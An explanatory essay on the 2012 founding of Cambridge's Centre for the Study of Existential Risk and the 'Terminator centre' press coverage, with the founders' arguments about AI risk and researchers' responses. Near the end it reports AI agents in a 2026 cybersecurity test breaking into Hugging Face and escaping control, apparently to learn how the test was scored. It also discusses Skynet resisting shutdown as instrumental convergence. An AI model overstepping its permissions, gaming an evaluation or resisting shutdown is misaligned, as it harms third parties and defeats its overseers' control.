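# The "Terminator centre" headlines about Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2012)

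## What Cambridge announced in November 2012

On Sunday 25 November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced that a philosopher, an astronomer and a software engineer wanted to set up a centre there to study threats to human survival. British newspapers referred to the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, collected the headlines, at least one of which reported the opening of a "Terminator centre".

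The founders called it the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished such threats from the personal, local and endurable hazards that people have always lived with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later became CSER's executive director, described a less obvious case than extinction to the Templeton World Charity Foundation, in which people survive a nuclear war but the planet is so damaged that they struggle to rebuild civilisation.

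The founders had a narrower set of risks in mind. Huw Price, the philosopher among them, explained in a *New York Times* essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), that they meant catastrophic risks that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. Asteroids and volcanoes could also wipe out humanity, but Price thought that scientists already studied those fairly well and that they were probably the smaller danger.

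### The founders

In the summer of 2011, Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, and asked what he was working on. According to Price's essay, Tallinn spent a lot of his time on the dangers of artificial intelligence and put his chance of dying in an AI accident as high as his chance of dying from heart disease or cancer. In the version Price gave for the press release, Tallinn thought the AI accident "more likely" than the diseases, but only "in his pessimistic moments".

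Price doesn't say in his essay why the two of them were in Copenhagen. They were most likely there for a conference of the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds physics research, at the end of that August. Tallinn spoke at the conference about machines wiping out humanity. *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, described the talk the next day. The blogger admitted to not taking the matter very seriously, and a reader brought up Skynet in the comments.

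Price already knew the third founder, Martin Rees, a cosmologist who was then Master of Trinity College and had been president of the Royal Society. Rees had been voicing his worries publicly for years. His book *Our Final Century* came out in 2003, and in an article at the time, *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, he warned that even one embittered loner could be too many in a connected world open to "bio" or "cyber" threats. People mostly remember the book for its odds, which the website io9 summed up in a 2012 interview with Rees as a 50 per cent chance that humanity survives until the next century. When io9 asked whether he had changed his mind, Rees said the odds were about the same, but he then described his worry as something that would "significantly set back civilization", which is much milder than extinction.

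Price thought he could act as "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity and introduced him to Rees, and by the spring of 2012 they were planning a centre.

### A website, some advisers and a plan

Very little of the centre existed when the university announced it. Readers of Less Wrong, an online forum where people had discussed existential risk for years, could have heard of the project in April 2012. In November, a reader who had missed the news started a thread, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), and remarked that the centre did not seem to have published anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford institute that had studied existential risk since 2005, replied that CSER did not yet exist "in a practical sense". It had no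 staff, and the founders were still raising seed money.

The preliminary list of advisers that io9 saw included Bostrom, the philosopher David Chalmers, the geneticist George Church, the physicist Max Tegmark and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener. The field was very small, and Bostrom told the site that a successful Cambridge centre might add "maybe one fifth" to all the effort humanity was putting into securing its long-term future.

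They also had a website, under a name that took some time to settle. Both io9 and Coghlan (2012), in *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, a *New Scientist* report published the day after the announcement, used the name Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. The project already existed and hoped to become the centre. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* quoted the site and listed the subjects of study as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change, along with the fear of intelligent machines. The founders also wrote on the website that the seriousness of the risks was hard to assess, and that this was itself a cause for concern.

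The university planned to launch the centre in 2013, but in September of that year the *NZ Herald* still called it "a loose coalition of scholars". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that Price and Rees were writing the grant applications themselves, and that Tallinn was providing seed funding and helping to design the website.

### The press release

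Most reporters worked from a University of Cambridge text titled "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". The invention is a thinking machine, and the text starts with the mathematician who described it, I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the machine that sets it off "the last invention that man need ever make", as quoted in organism.earth's collection. Good was hopeful about the prospect and thought human survival depended on building the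 machine early. The paper appeared in *Advances in Computers*, a technical series, not in *New Scientist* as the university said.

In the second paragraph, the university added that Good went on to advise Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose best-known character, HAL, is a computer that kills people. The body of the release therefore mentions science fiction three paragraphs before it mentions the centre. After two paragraphs on the spread of computers and the pace of technology, the release describes the proposal and lists the technologies that might threaten the species: "from developments in bio and nanotechnology to extreme climate change and even artificial intelligence".

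The next ten paragraphs are nearly all about AI, although that "even" makes it sound like the exception. Price talks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human mind rather than one built for a single task such as chess. Tallinn's remark about cancer and heart disease comes next, followed by the growth of computing power, the self-improving machine, and a comparison with gorillas. Rees first appears in the sixteenth paragraph, with the titles of two of his books. The release ends with the advisers, the case for doing this at Cambridge, and a joke from Price about the university reaching its thousandth birthday.

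The body has 20 paragraphs. By a rough count, 11 are about AI, or 12 including a passage on how technology has taken over from evolution, which leads into the subject. Biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change get half a sentence between them, apart from a mention of biotechnology in the summary at the top, with no explanation of how any of them might kill everyone. Nuclear war does not appear at all, though Coghlan listed it a day later and Rees put it first when he listed the dangers on American radio.

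### The argument about machines

Price and Tallinn had made their case more fully that summer in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for general readers in The Conversation. CSER's own copy, titled *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), is dated 5 August. The article begins by noting that we send robots to inspect suspicious packages, then asks, "what if the robots are the risk?" Price and Tallinn had therefore used the image of dangerous robots themselves before the headlines did.

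Price and Tallinn's argument starts from the human brain. Nature has already fitted human-level intelligence into a space the size of a skull, so matter can think, and the level a machine would have to reach is fixed. Anyone who holds that machines will never reach it needs to explain why human technology cannot do what evolution did. Price and Tallinn did not consider the poor record of AI research a sufficient reason. Sceptics had once said similar things about flying machines, even though birds showed that flight was possible.

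They compared this fixed bar with the progress of computers. The computing power of a chip was doubling about every two years, and programs built for single tasks had overtaken people at chess and trivia games and were moving into driving and speech recognition. A rising curve and a horizontal line, they wrote, "seem destined to intersect". This is the weakest step in the argument, because transistor counts and chess results do not measure general intelligence, and they conceded that nobody knew how big the gap was. Price made a better argument in his essay a few months later, where he left out the curve and asked doubters how far up the scale of animal intelligence a machine could climb, perhaps as far as a fish or an early mammal. Wherever they stopped, they had to say what biology did next that no machine could do. Price had no idea what the answer might be. His question doesn't show that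 such machines are near, but it makes it hard to argue that they will never exist.

Most of the work that people hand over to computers is harmless or useful, but programming is a special case because it governs how fast technology advances. Once computers program better than people, technology advances at the speed of computers instead of human thought, and Good's intelligence explosion follows.

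Price and Tallinn expected machines to be indifferent to people, unlike Skynet, which fights them. They reasoned that hostility, like love, happiness and the wish to survive, comes from an evolutionary history that computer programs do not share. Indifference could still be dangerous. In their example, gorillas are dying out mostly because humans arrange the environment to suit themselves, and hardly at all because humans bear them ill will. A machine could harm people in the same way while pursuing an ordinary goal. In his essay, Price describes an automated furniture factory that works out that it could make far more furniture by taking over resources on which human lives depend. In *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, the Associated Press report by Hui (2012), he spoke of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us".

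The Backreaction blogger had objected to this part a year earlier, after the Copenhagen talk, arguing that a truly intelligent species would understand that life is precious, and that creatures destroy it out of negligence or stupidity. The decline of gorillas counts against that, since humans are intelligent and many are fond of gorillas, yet the gorillas are disappearing anyway. If Price and Tallinn are right about where values come from, a machine would lack that fondness unless somebody managed to put it there.

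### Uncertainty and reputation

Price and Tallinn gave no probabilities for any of this and almost no dates, though the August article mentions the middle of the century, based on Oxford research into copying human brains in software. In the press release Price said that nobody was in a position to predict such things with certainty, "but that's the point!" He and Tallinn needed only the modest claim that an unlikely danger can still justify precautions, just as we send a robot to check a suspicious package even though few contain bombs. Price later gave the principle a slogan in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023): the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

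Many dangers that meet a threshold that low will come to nothing, and part of the centre's job was to be sorting them. Few academics wanted to do this. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, recalled telling Rees in the spring of 2012 that some of the subjects they had in mind seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unexamined only because of their reputation. From then on they thought of CSER as a counterweight that would lend Cambridge's good name to neglected questions for long enough to find out which ones deserved attention. Price made the same case in the press release, where he granted that the ideas could seem like science fiction and called it an added danger if that kept them out of "serious" research.

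This may partly explain the release's odd proportions. AGI, unlike climate change, needed Cambridge to make it respectable. The drawback, easy to see in hindsight, was that the university had to put the flakiest subject on the list at the front to lend it respectability.

### What worried each of them

Price and Tallinn would also have put AI at the front of the list. Price wrote in his essay that he had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. But when an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation asked him some years later which risk would keep him awake, he chose AI.

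Rees had other fears. Before the announcement he had told io9 that it would be premature to single out one technology, but, as Price noted, his work gave most attention to biotechnology. A commenter in the Less Wrong thread recalled that Rees had offered bets on a biological catastrophe with around a million deaths. After the announcement Brooke Gladstone interviewed him for *On the Media*, a radio programme from WNYC Studios, and asked which existential risk he considered least probable. He named the runaway computer, and said he hoped it had "no probability" but didn't know.

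Price and Rees were partly answering different questions. Price told the Templeton interviewer that an engineered pandemic might kill millions without ending the species or its civilisation. A truly existential risk from biology, he said, would take something worse, such as a virus that attacks every kind of grass. AI seemed to him to lead either to something wonderful or to disaster, with little in between. Rees, in the same set of interviews, cared more about who could do the damage. A bomb programme needs large special-purpose plants that inspectors can find, but many university laboratories have the equipment to make a dangerous virus, and he did not believe that any government could police it all. Readers will tend to side with Price if they rank dangers by how bad the worst case is, and with Rees if they rank them by how soon a small group could bring one about.

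Reporters who had only the press release could not have known that the three founders differed. Nearly all the founders' quotes in it are from Price, and none are from Rees.

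## How newspapers turned the announcement into a "Terminator centre"

Newspapers added the words "robot" and "Terminator", neither of which appears in the University of Cambridge's press release. By the early hours of Tuesday 27 November, a paper in India was already copying their coverage.

### Sunday 25 November

The Sunday Times was probably the first paper to run the story. The article itself has not been found, but Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a database of British newspapers and quoted a passage that the paper ran that November. In the passage, Rees doesn't mention robots. He describes two types of risk, one from the damage people are collectively doing to the environment and the other from "the huge empowerment of individuals" in a networked world, where a computer failure or a pandemic can spread. Nerlich doesn't give the article's exact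 date, but Less Wrong readers were discussing it soon after the announcement, so it most likely came out on 25 November.

Hui's report for the Associated Press went out the same day and opened with the question of whether computers could "become cleverer than humans and take over the world". It included quotes from Price that were not in the university's text, among them his admission that people tend to regard the subject as "a flakey concern". Hui mentioned the film *2001* and its computer HAL, but not the Terminator. By 5.22 p.m. site time, someone had started a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, *The end of the world is nigh* (2012), which also linked to coverage by the Huffington Post and the technology site TG Daily.

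The Associated Press misspelled Jaan Tallinn's first name as "Jann", which is handy for tracing its text. The same "Jann" is in The Independent's *Will machines kill mankind?*, in TIME's *Rise of the Machines* and in a New Zealand report dated that Sunday, by Satherley (2012), *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*

Satherley opened with the plot of *The Terminator* and asked whether it could become a reality. The report also repeated a list from the Huffington Post of the "four greatest threats" that the centre would look into: artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology. The press release contains neither that phrase nor any mention of nuclear war, so the list came from somewhere else. If the date on Satherley's page is in New Zealand time, the list was already out before 11 on Sunday morning in London, when it was midnight in New Zealand.

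### Who wrote it first

Either of two tabloids, the Daily Mail or the Sun, may have coined the label "Terminator centre". Neither paper's original article has been found, so the evidence comes from other people's copies.

The Mail's version survives in Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), which credits the Mail. It appeared at 5.43 a.m. Indian time on the Tuesday. The Indian Panorama's *Cambridge to study risks posed by robots* has the same opening and also credits the Mail. The Sun's version survives in Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, which has the Sun's name at the top.

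The print version of the Fox page is dated 22 October 2015, but the story cannot have first run then. The text says the centre "is to open", and one of the links beside it leads to a report that Google might avoid an American antitrust investigation, which ended in January 2013.

The two texts are too alike to be independent. Both list the same "four greatest threats" in the same order. Both call Rees the astronomer royal and one of the world's top or leading cosmologists, and the press release uses neither description. One paper may have rewritten the other, or both may have rewritten a third. The Sunday Times is the obvious candidate for the third, since it had quotes from Rees. The Mail also used the press release. Its paragraph on I. J. Good follows the university's almost word for word, including the mistaken claim that he wrote for *New Scientist*, which was later repeated in India.

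Of the two tabloids, the Mail is more likely to have been first. Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet*, which was online by Monday, credited the Mail's website with drawing attention to the launch. *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI*, on the programmers' news site Slashdot, quotes an unnamed article in nearly the same words as the Mail's text in the Indian papers. The Sun's version may have come later, because it has Rees saying that people are "in denial" about unlikely but catastrophic events, and he used almost the same sentence in a Guardian article that week. If the Sun took the line from there, it was not first, though Rees may well have used the line before.

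The most likely order is that the Sunday Times reported the plan, the Mail rewrote the report and added the Terminator reference, and the Sun followed. The evidence does not prove this. Nerlich, who had access to the newspaper database, wrote only that "some tabloids" used the phrase, and a headline writer at the Sunday Times could have used it first.

### Under the headlines

The articles usually told a wider story than their headlines, and sometimes contradicted them. In the version Fox News reprinted, the Sun first says that scientists will study "threats posed to humanity by robots". Two sentences later it says the centre will study four threats, three of which have nothing to do with robots. The next paragraph describes Skynet's genocidal war on humanity. Price then explains that the worry is about intelligences that are "simply indifferent to us", unlike Skynet in the film. He also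 lists things machines can already do better than people, such as chess and driving. The list resembles one in the article he and Tallinn had published in August, which may be where the Sun found the quotation.

The BBC ran the headline "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied" over a picture of the Terminator, but oddly left artificial intelligence out of its list of the dangers that the centre would study. The list evidently comes from the project's website. The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) had quoted the website's wording in June, which lists "progress in AI", biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. The BBC gave the last four in the same order and dropped the first, presumably because the writer thought the headline had covered it.

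The BBC also reported that the scientists said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about a potential robot uprising. In Hui's report, Price says that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous", because nobody knows how serious or how distant the risks are. He was talking about computers that direct resources to their own goals, and the BBC added the idea of an uprising.

The lists compare as follows.

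| Hazard | Project website | Press release | BBC | The Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Biotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial life | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear war | No | No | No | Yes |

Every list of risks includes biotechnology and climate change, but neither made a headline. The source of *The Sun*'s mention of nuclear war is less clear. The founders had not put it on their website, but *The Register* and *New Scientist* both included it on the Monday, so Rees or Price may have mentioned it to reporters.

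By Tuesday, coverage was mixing up the lists of threats. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) repeated the BBC's four hazards but called them the "four greatest threats", the tabloids' phrase for a different four. The BBC's list did not include artificial intelligence, so a literal reader would have concluded that the centre would not study it, despite the headline.

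HuffPost UK's *Robogeddon* was one of the few articles to quote the website's list in full. It described the hazards other than robots, including climate change, as "possible, though fringe, causes of humanity's ultimate downfall".

### "More likely to die from robots than cancer"

One sentence from the press release changed a lot in two days. In it, Price recalled the taxi ride in Copenhagen and said that Tallinn, "in his pessimistic moments", thought he had a greater chance of dying in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease.

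The Register, a British technology site with a tabloid style, ran the story on Monday. A Less Wrong user copied the article's opening into the post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*. The opening reports Tallinn's remark fairly accurately, crediting Price for the account that Tallinn "sometimes feels" an AI accident is likelier to kill him than cancer is. The subheading, as listed by Practical Ethics, was "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

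The Register put those words in quotation marks, although nobody had said them. The quotation left out heart disease and turned an AI accident, which could be a piece of software doing something its makers did not foresee, into robots. It also left out Tallinn's pessimistic moments, and this was the most damaging change because it presented one man's mood as fact. The change from "he" to "you" is probably the most defensible, because Tallinn was worried about an accident that would kill everybody, and his chance of dying in it would be much the same as the reader's.

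The Wooster then took the subheading further in *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?*, a post on the forums of the games magazine The Escapist. The post cited The Register as its source and answered the question in its title with "Probably Robots", though its body also included the words "sometimes feels". One reader guessed cancer in the comments, saying that it had already tried to kill them once, while the case for robots was that "a coder watched the Terminator movies".

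Price's own account also changed. His earlier version put the chance of death by AI higher than the others, but his January 2013 essay put it only "as high as" them. Price was in the taxi, and he gave the two versions about two months apart. Tallinn may have said either, or something in between. The subheading could not have come from the essay, though, and The Register had the more careful wording in front of it when it wrote the subheading.

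Newspapers could easily have printed the full sentence. *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, in the Manchester student newspaper The Mancunion, quoted all of it, including the words about pessimistic moments, although its headline was as silly as any other paper's.

### Copies of copies

Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) wrongly presented two quotes in The Register's article, about the gorillas and the "Pandora's box" moment, as things Price had said "in an interview yesterday with The Register". The Register had taken both from the university's press release, where they appear almost word for word. The news agency UPI also based its account on The Register's, as Space Daily's *Study of risks to humankind proposed* (2012) shows, so a newspaper that subscribed to UPI could print a tabloid's reading of a press release as wire copy. The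 Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) credited the BBC instead and added the phrase "Terminator style", then told readers that the risks did not have to be as theatrical as Skynet.

Coverage further from the source was less accurate. RTTNews' *Cambridge Univ To Open Center For "terminator-like Studies"* listed the same four threats as the tabloids but called the centre the Centre for the Study of External Risk. In Italy, Blitz Quotidiano's *La rivolta delle macchine* reported that the centre had been renamed the "Terminator Centre", which was a British nickname, and that its founders were contemplating an outright rebellion by artificial intelligences.

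Broadcasters used the film too. WNYC Studios opened its interview with Rees with a clip in which a character explains what a Terminator is made of. On Wednesday 28 November the radio station Voice of Russia held a half-hour panel on the subject. One panellist wrote in the column net.wars (2012) that the discussion was all about killer robots, although the columnist thought synthetic biology seemed a much more immediate danger. The conversation was apparently good. It also covered consciousness and automated trading, and nearly everyone agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to predict when machines might become dangerous.

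TIME also began with the films, which it linked to a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but its reporter had spoken to Price by phone and the article went on to cover other risks. Price told the magazine that the centre would look at more than AI and that advances in biotechnology were equally concerning, because "the number of individuals needed to wipe us all out is declining quite steeply". The call seems to have made the article more accurate than the press release alone would have.

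### How many Terminators

The only count of the film references comes from a comment on the Less Wrong post *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*, which offered "a small selection" of two days' coverage. The commenter went through the 16 stories in it. Eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and 11 mentioned the films in the text. Some had only the picture and some only the mention, so between 12 and 15 of the 16 used the Terminator in some way. HAL came up less often. Only *New Scientist* had no Terminator picture and no mention of HAL or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

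The count is weak evidence about the press in general, and it can't support a claim that half of all the coverage had the picture. One person chose the stories without giving a reason, at a time when Google News was showing 119 sources, and had already remarked on how many Terminator photographs there were. One reader did the counting. The surviving online copy of the post links to only six stories, so nobody can repeat the count. The 16 stories were also not independent, because these outlets took so much from one another. The count does show that a reader who followed the story in those two days would have had trouble avoiding the film.

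*New Scientist* did not mention the film, but its list of dangers began with "robots that escape our control", ahead of nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. Coghlan opened the article by saying that the end was not nigh, though it could be "unless we constrain our own technological ingenuity". The first person quoted was Rees, on threats from human activity in general.

Rees wrote the other exception himself, for the Guardian. The Less Wrong reader who did the count described it as short and clear, with no science fiction in the body and more attention to risks other than AI, but the paper had put a Terminator reference in the header. The Mancunion quoted Rees as saying that people are in denial about "low-probability high-consequence events", with the recent financial crash as his example. The Sun used the sentence about denial but not the example. Higher Ed Dive, an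 American trade site for universities, then summarised the Sun's text and told its readers that the centre would study "low-probability high-risk" events such as the one in the *Terminator* films.

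## How the founders and other researchers responded

Martin Rees took the coverage well. Brooke Gladstone of WNYC Studios remarked to him that journalists love stories about imminent destruction. He agreed, and said this one had "all the ingredients of a good story", with its pictures of robots and the Terminator. Gladstone, who had opened the programme with a clip from the film, admitted she had fallen for it. Rees also said that a big article in a British newspaper, presumably the Sunday Times, had brought a "generally positive response" that amazed him.

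Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, said that the risks that appeal most to journalists "may be the least probable ones" and that people were in denial about others. He wanted more academics to work out which risks deserved attention, because hardly anyone was thinking about them and "flaky scare mongers" could take over the subject. He also hoped to "exert a bit of propaganda".

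Huw Price told the news agency AFP that the founders were trying to push the subject forward "in the respectable scientific community". The Estonian-Canadian site EWR printed the remark under the headline *Risk of a Terminator Style Robot Uprising to be Studied* (2012). In an essay two months later, Price conceded that worrying about catastrophe had "image problems", but he blamed optimism and a feeling that caution isn't cool, and did not mention the newspapers. Borrowing a comparison from Jaan Tallinn, he wrote that most people agree seat belts make sense but many don't wear them in taxis, some of the English perhaps for fear of hurting the driver's feelings.

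Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was at FHI and in touch with the founders, wrote in the Less Wrong thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* that they had run a deliberate "media splash" campaign for a week. He was pleased with one result: "Even the term getting out there is a positive!"

### The complaint about the Sunday Times

Ó hÉigeartaigh was less happy with the Sunday Times article, which he called "a bit unfortunate". He said that people at FHI were not too impressed by the journalist's work. He listed no errors, but warned that the more controversial statements were the journalist's own thoughts, a point he had missed when he first skimmed the piece. Another user, lukeprog, mentioned "serious errors" but didn't list them there either.

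The one error on record concerns the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit then called the Singularity Institute, not the Terminator. The journalist, Bryan Appleyard, had interviewed MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Appleyard, Yudkowsky said "You would not kill a baby", implying that programmers could easily give a machine this norm. Appleyard thought this simplistic and pointed out that SS officers had killed babies routinely. MIRI replied in *Once again, a reporter thinks our positions are the opposite of what they are* (2012) that it had spent a decade arguing the reverse. Its researchers thought human values were too complex to program directly, and criticised people who proposed to try.

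Appleyard also credited the Cambridge group with "a much more sophisticated grasp" of the issues, and quoted Price as saying that human minds occupy a small corner of all possible forms of intelligence. Yudkowsky had made the same point in a paper he wrote in 2005.

MIRI told Appleyard about the mistake, but he denied making one. Yudkowsky may well have said the sentence about the baby. But the claim after "implying" is Appleyard's own inference, and it contradicts what Yudkowsky and his colleagues had published, so MIRI has the better case.

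### The silliness heuristic

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, was more interested in why the robot pictures mattered. In his post for Practical Ethics, he imagined experts giving very different odds that an asteroid would hit the Earth. Most people would happily pay astronomers to find out more, even if the risk was probably low. But most would refuse to investigate the risk from summoning demons, and Sandberg agreed with them. He complained that many people dismiss dangerous AI in the same way without checking whether experts disagree about it, which they do.

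They go by the surface of the claim and think, "oh, that's just silly!" Sandberg called this mental short cut the silliness heuristic, and distinguished four kinds of silliness:

- Epistemic silliness belongs to claims that look false, absurd or wildly improbable, or that lack credible experts and evidence.
- Practical silliness belongs to claims that would change nothing for the listener, true or false.
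- Social silliness comes from association with low-status people or ideas. Anyone who considers the claim risks looking foolish.
- Political silliness belongs to claims that a community would rather not discuss, because the discussion might do harm, the claim has few supporters, or it offends against something sacred.

Only epistemic silliness bears on whether a claim is true, and Sandberg thought that even there people mostly match patterns and seldom estimate a probability. People also take a sound claim less seriously when it resembles a silly one. Matching patterns filters out a lot of nonsense in everyday life, but it works badly for unprecedented dangers because nobody has experience of them to base intuitions on.

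Some risks are too small to bother with, and a reply under the post suggested ignoring any with less than a one in seven billion chance per year of killing everybody. That threshold comes to about one expected death a year. Showing that a risk is that small is difficult. If three independent arguments are each 99.9 per cent certain, there is still a one in a billion chance that all of them are wrong, so a fourth is needed to get below the threshold.

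Sandberg then explained how the pictures reinforce the heuristic. Journalists report what grabs attention, and "staid old Cambridge" looking at wild threats makes a good contrast. They illustrate the story with images everyone knows, so they depict automation gone wrong as the Terminator, whatever the researchers said. Other outlets copy the story or comment on it, distorting it a little more each time. The public, including journalists, gets its idea of the subject from these distorted stories, and journalists start their next story from that idea.

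Researchers can try to avoid this, but each approach has drawbacks. They can make their work sound boring. Sandberg suggested "Reducing the risk of intelligence excursions" as a suitably bland name, but grant bodies would then ignore the work along with everybody else. They can talk only to important people, who are just as prone to the heuristic and often more worried about looking foolish. They can play down whatever sounds radical, but then they give up what makes research important and soon spend their time telling bolder colleagues to shut up. Sandberg preferred to lead people slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, though this doesn't fit in a sound bite and he thought it might take a lifetime.

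### Who supplied the science fiction

The copying that week went much as Sandberg described. His account fits the start of the story less well, because he wrote as if researchers explain themselves clearly and the media then add the film references. Price and Tallinn had asked in August whether robots were the risk, and the University of Cambridge mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* in the second paragraph of its article, so headline writers only had to replace that film with *The Terminator*.

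The founders' own method isn't on Sandberg's list either. They hoped Cambridge's reputation would remove the subject's social silliness. But if silliness spreads by association, the link with robots could also make Cambridge look foolish. The contrast between Cambridge and robots made the story worth printing, so the founders could hardly use the university's name without inviting jokes.

An English professor who studied superheroes made the joke at length in an open letter to CSER, *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, published by The Hooded Utilitarian. The professor wrote that it was rare "to find folks willing to look sillier than me". The letter also seriously objected that the centre's reading list described machines as a rival species, in language that recalled Victorian fears about evolution and race. Worries about humans merging with machines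 sounded to the professor like old worries about mixed blood. The objection works better against some of the writers on the list than against the founders, whose gorilla comparison assumes only competition for resources. Still, the professor had shared the reading list with a book club, and ended by urging the centre to carry on. The silliness seems to have drawn this reader in, although the silliness heuristic would predict that it discourages people from looking into a subject.

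The university also went on joking. Its fundraising page *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* says that a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist "could be the first line of a joke", but adds that CSER is "no laughing matter". In October 2015, three years after the headlines, the university opened its largest fundraising campaign to date, which it announced as *Dear World...Cambridge launches new fundraising campaign*. A fundraising poster in the same letter style read "Dear Robots, Can we be friends?"

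### Is the comparison fair?

The Less Wrong user who started the November thread wished that journalists could distinguish the humanoid Terminator that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays from the whole Terminator story, including Skynet. The user called the humanoid robot "wholly implausible" and "worse than useless", but thought a Skynet that launches every nuclear weapon "not completely far-fetched". The newspapers mostly used the robot.

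Many people who warn about AI also reject the comparison with Skynet, because they see Skynet as hating humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had damaged work on AI risk, since people picture robots with "a deep loathing for humanity" and find the idea ridiculous. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a Terminator on every article, and said nobody on his side expected computers to spontaneously turn nasty.

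A blogger who writes as skluug quoted both of them on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, then discussed the films themselves. In the first, Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fights back. Skynet kills people because they could stop it, and neither explanation mentions hatred. Its motive is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because it is unlikely to reach the goal otherwise.

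This answers the objection about malice fairly well, but it exposes a gap in the founders' argument. Price and Tallinn had counted the wish to survive among the products of evolution that a program would lack. Skynet has a reason to survive even though it didn't evolve, because a defence computer cannot defend anything once it is switched off. On this point the film is closer to the theory than their article was. Price was still right to distinguish indifference from malice, since his furniture factory would kill people as a side effect, while Skynet sets out to kill them.

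The film also shows a roughly even war between humans and machines. skluug noted that there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance, and that a machine far cleverer than humans would be "worse than Terminator". But people already know the story, and if they are told that AI risk is nothing like it and then hear about machines wiping out humanity, they may suspect the speaker of being evasive. Films have helped other causes. The philosopher Toby Ord has credited *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, along with a real comet that hit Jupiter, with winning support for defences against asteroids.

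Unlike an asteroid, however, a dangerous program need not look the way it does in films. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. They had escaped their makers' control, as Skynet does in the Terminator films, but they had no bodies and apparently no ill will.

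The complaint that the Terminator stands for only one hazard is harder to answer, and skluug's essay doesn't address it. Wendy Grossman, one of the Voice of Russia panellists, had made it days after the launch in the net.wars column *Robot wars* (2012), writing that killer robots had crowded out synthetic biology and climate change. For Grossman, the scariest new development on climate change was a sober report from the insurer Munich Re on what it was costing. Grossman's explanation for the imbalance was that people are biologically wired to credit anything that moves by itself with intelligence, so they think a robot vacuum cleaner is smarter than a dishwasher, when the reverse is true.

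Grossman did worry about killer machines, but of a less dramatic kind. Autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, and an operator with seconds to decide will probably accept whatever the machine suggests. James Cameron, who directed the first two Terminator films, has a similar fear. GamesRadar reports that he said in an interview that combining AI with weapons systems could lead to a "Terminator-style apocalypse", because decisions there happen so fast. The comparison probably suits military AI best, but neither the website nor the press release included military AI in its list of hazards.

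The roboticist Alan Winfield thought the subject itself was a distraction. In *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he imagined frightening people with all the ways faster-than-light travel might go wrong, until they forgot about climate change. The analogy was weak even then, because known physics seems to forbid faster-than-light travel but not intelligent machines.

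### Whether the label did harm

No known study has tested the label's effect, so the available evidence is indirect. A useful study would have shown some readers the story with a Terminator picture and others the same story without it, then asked both groups how seriously they took the centre.

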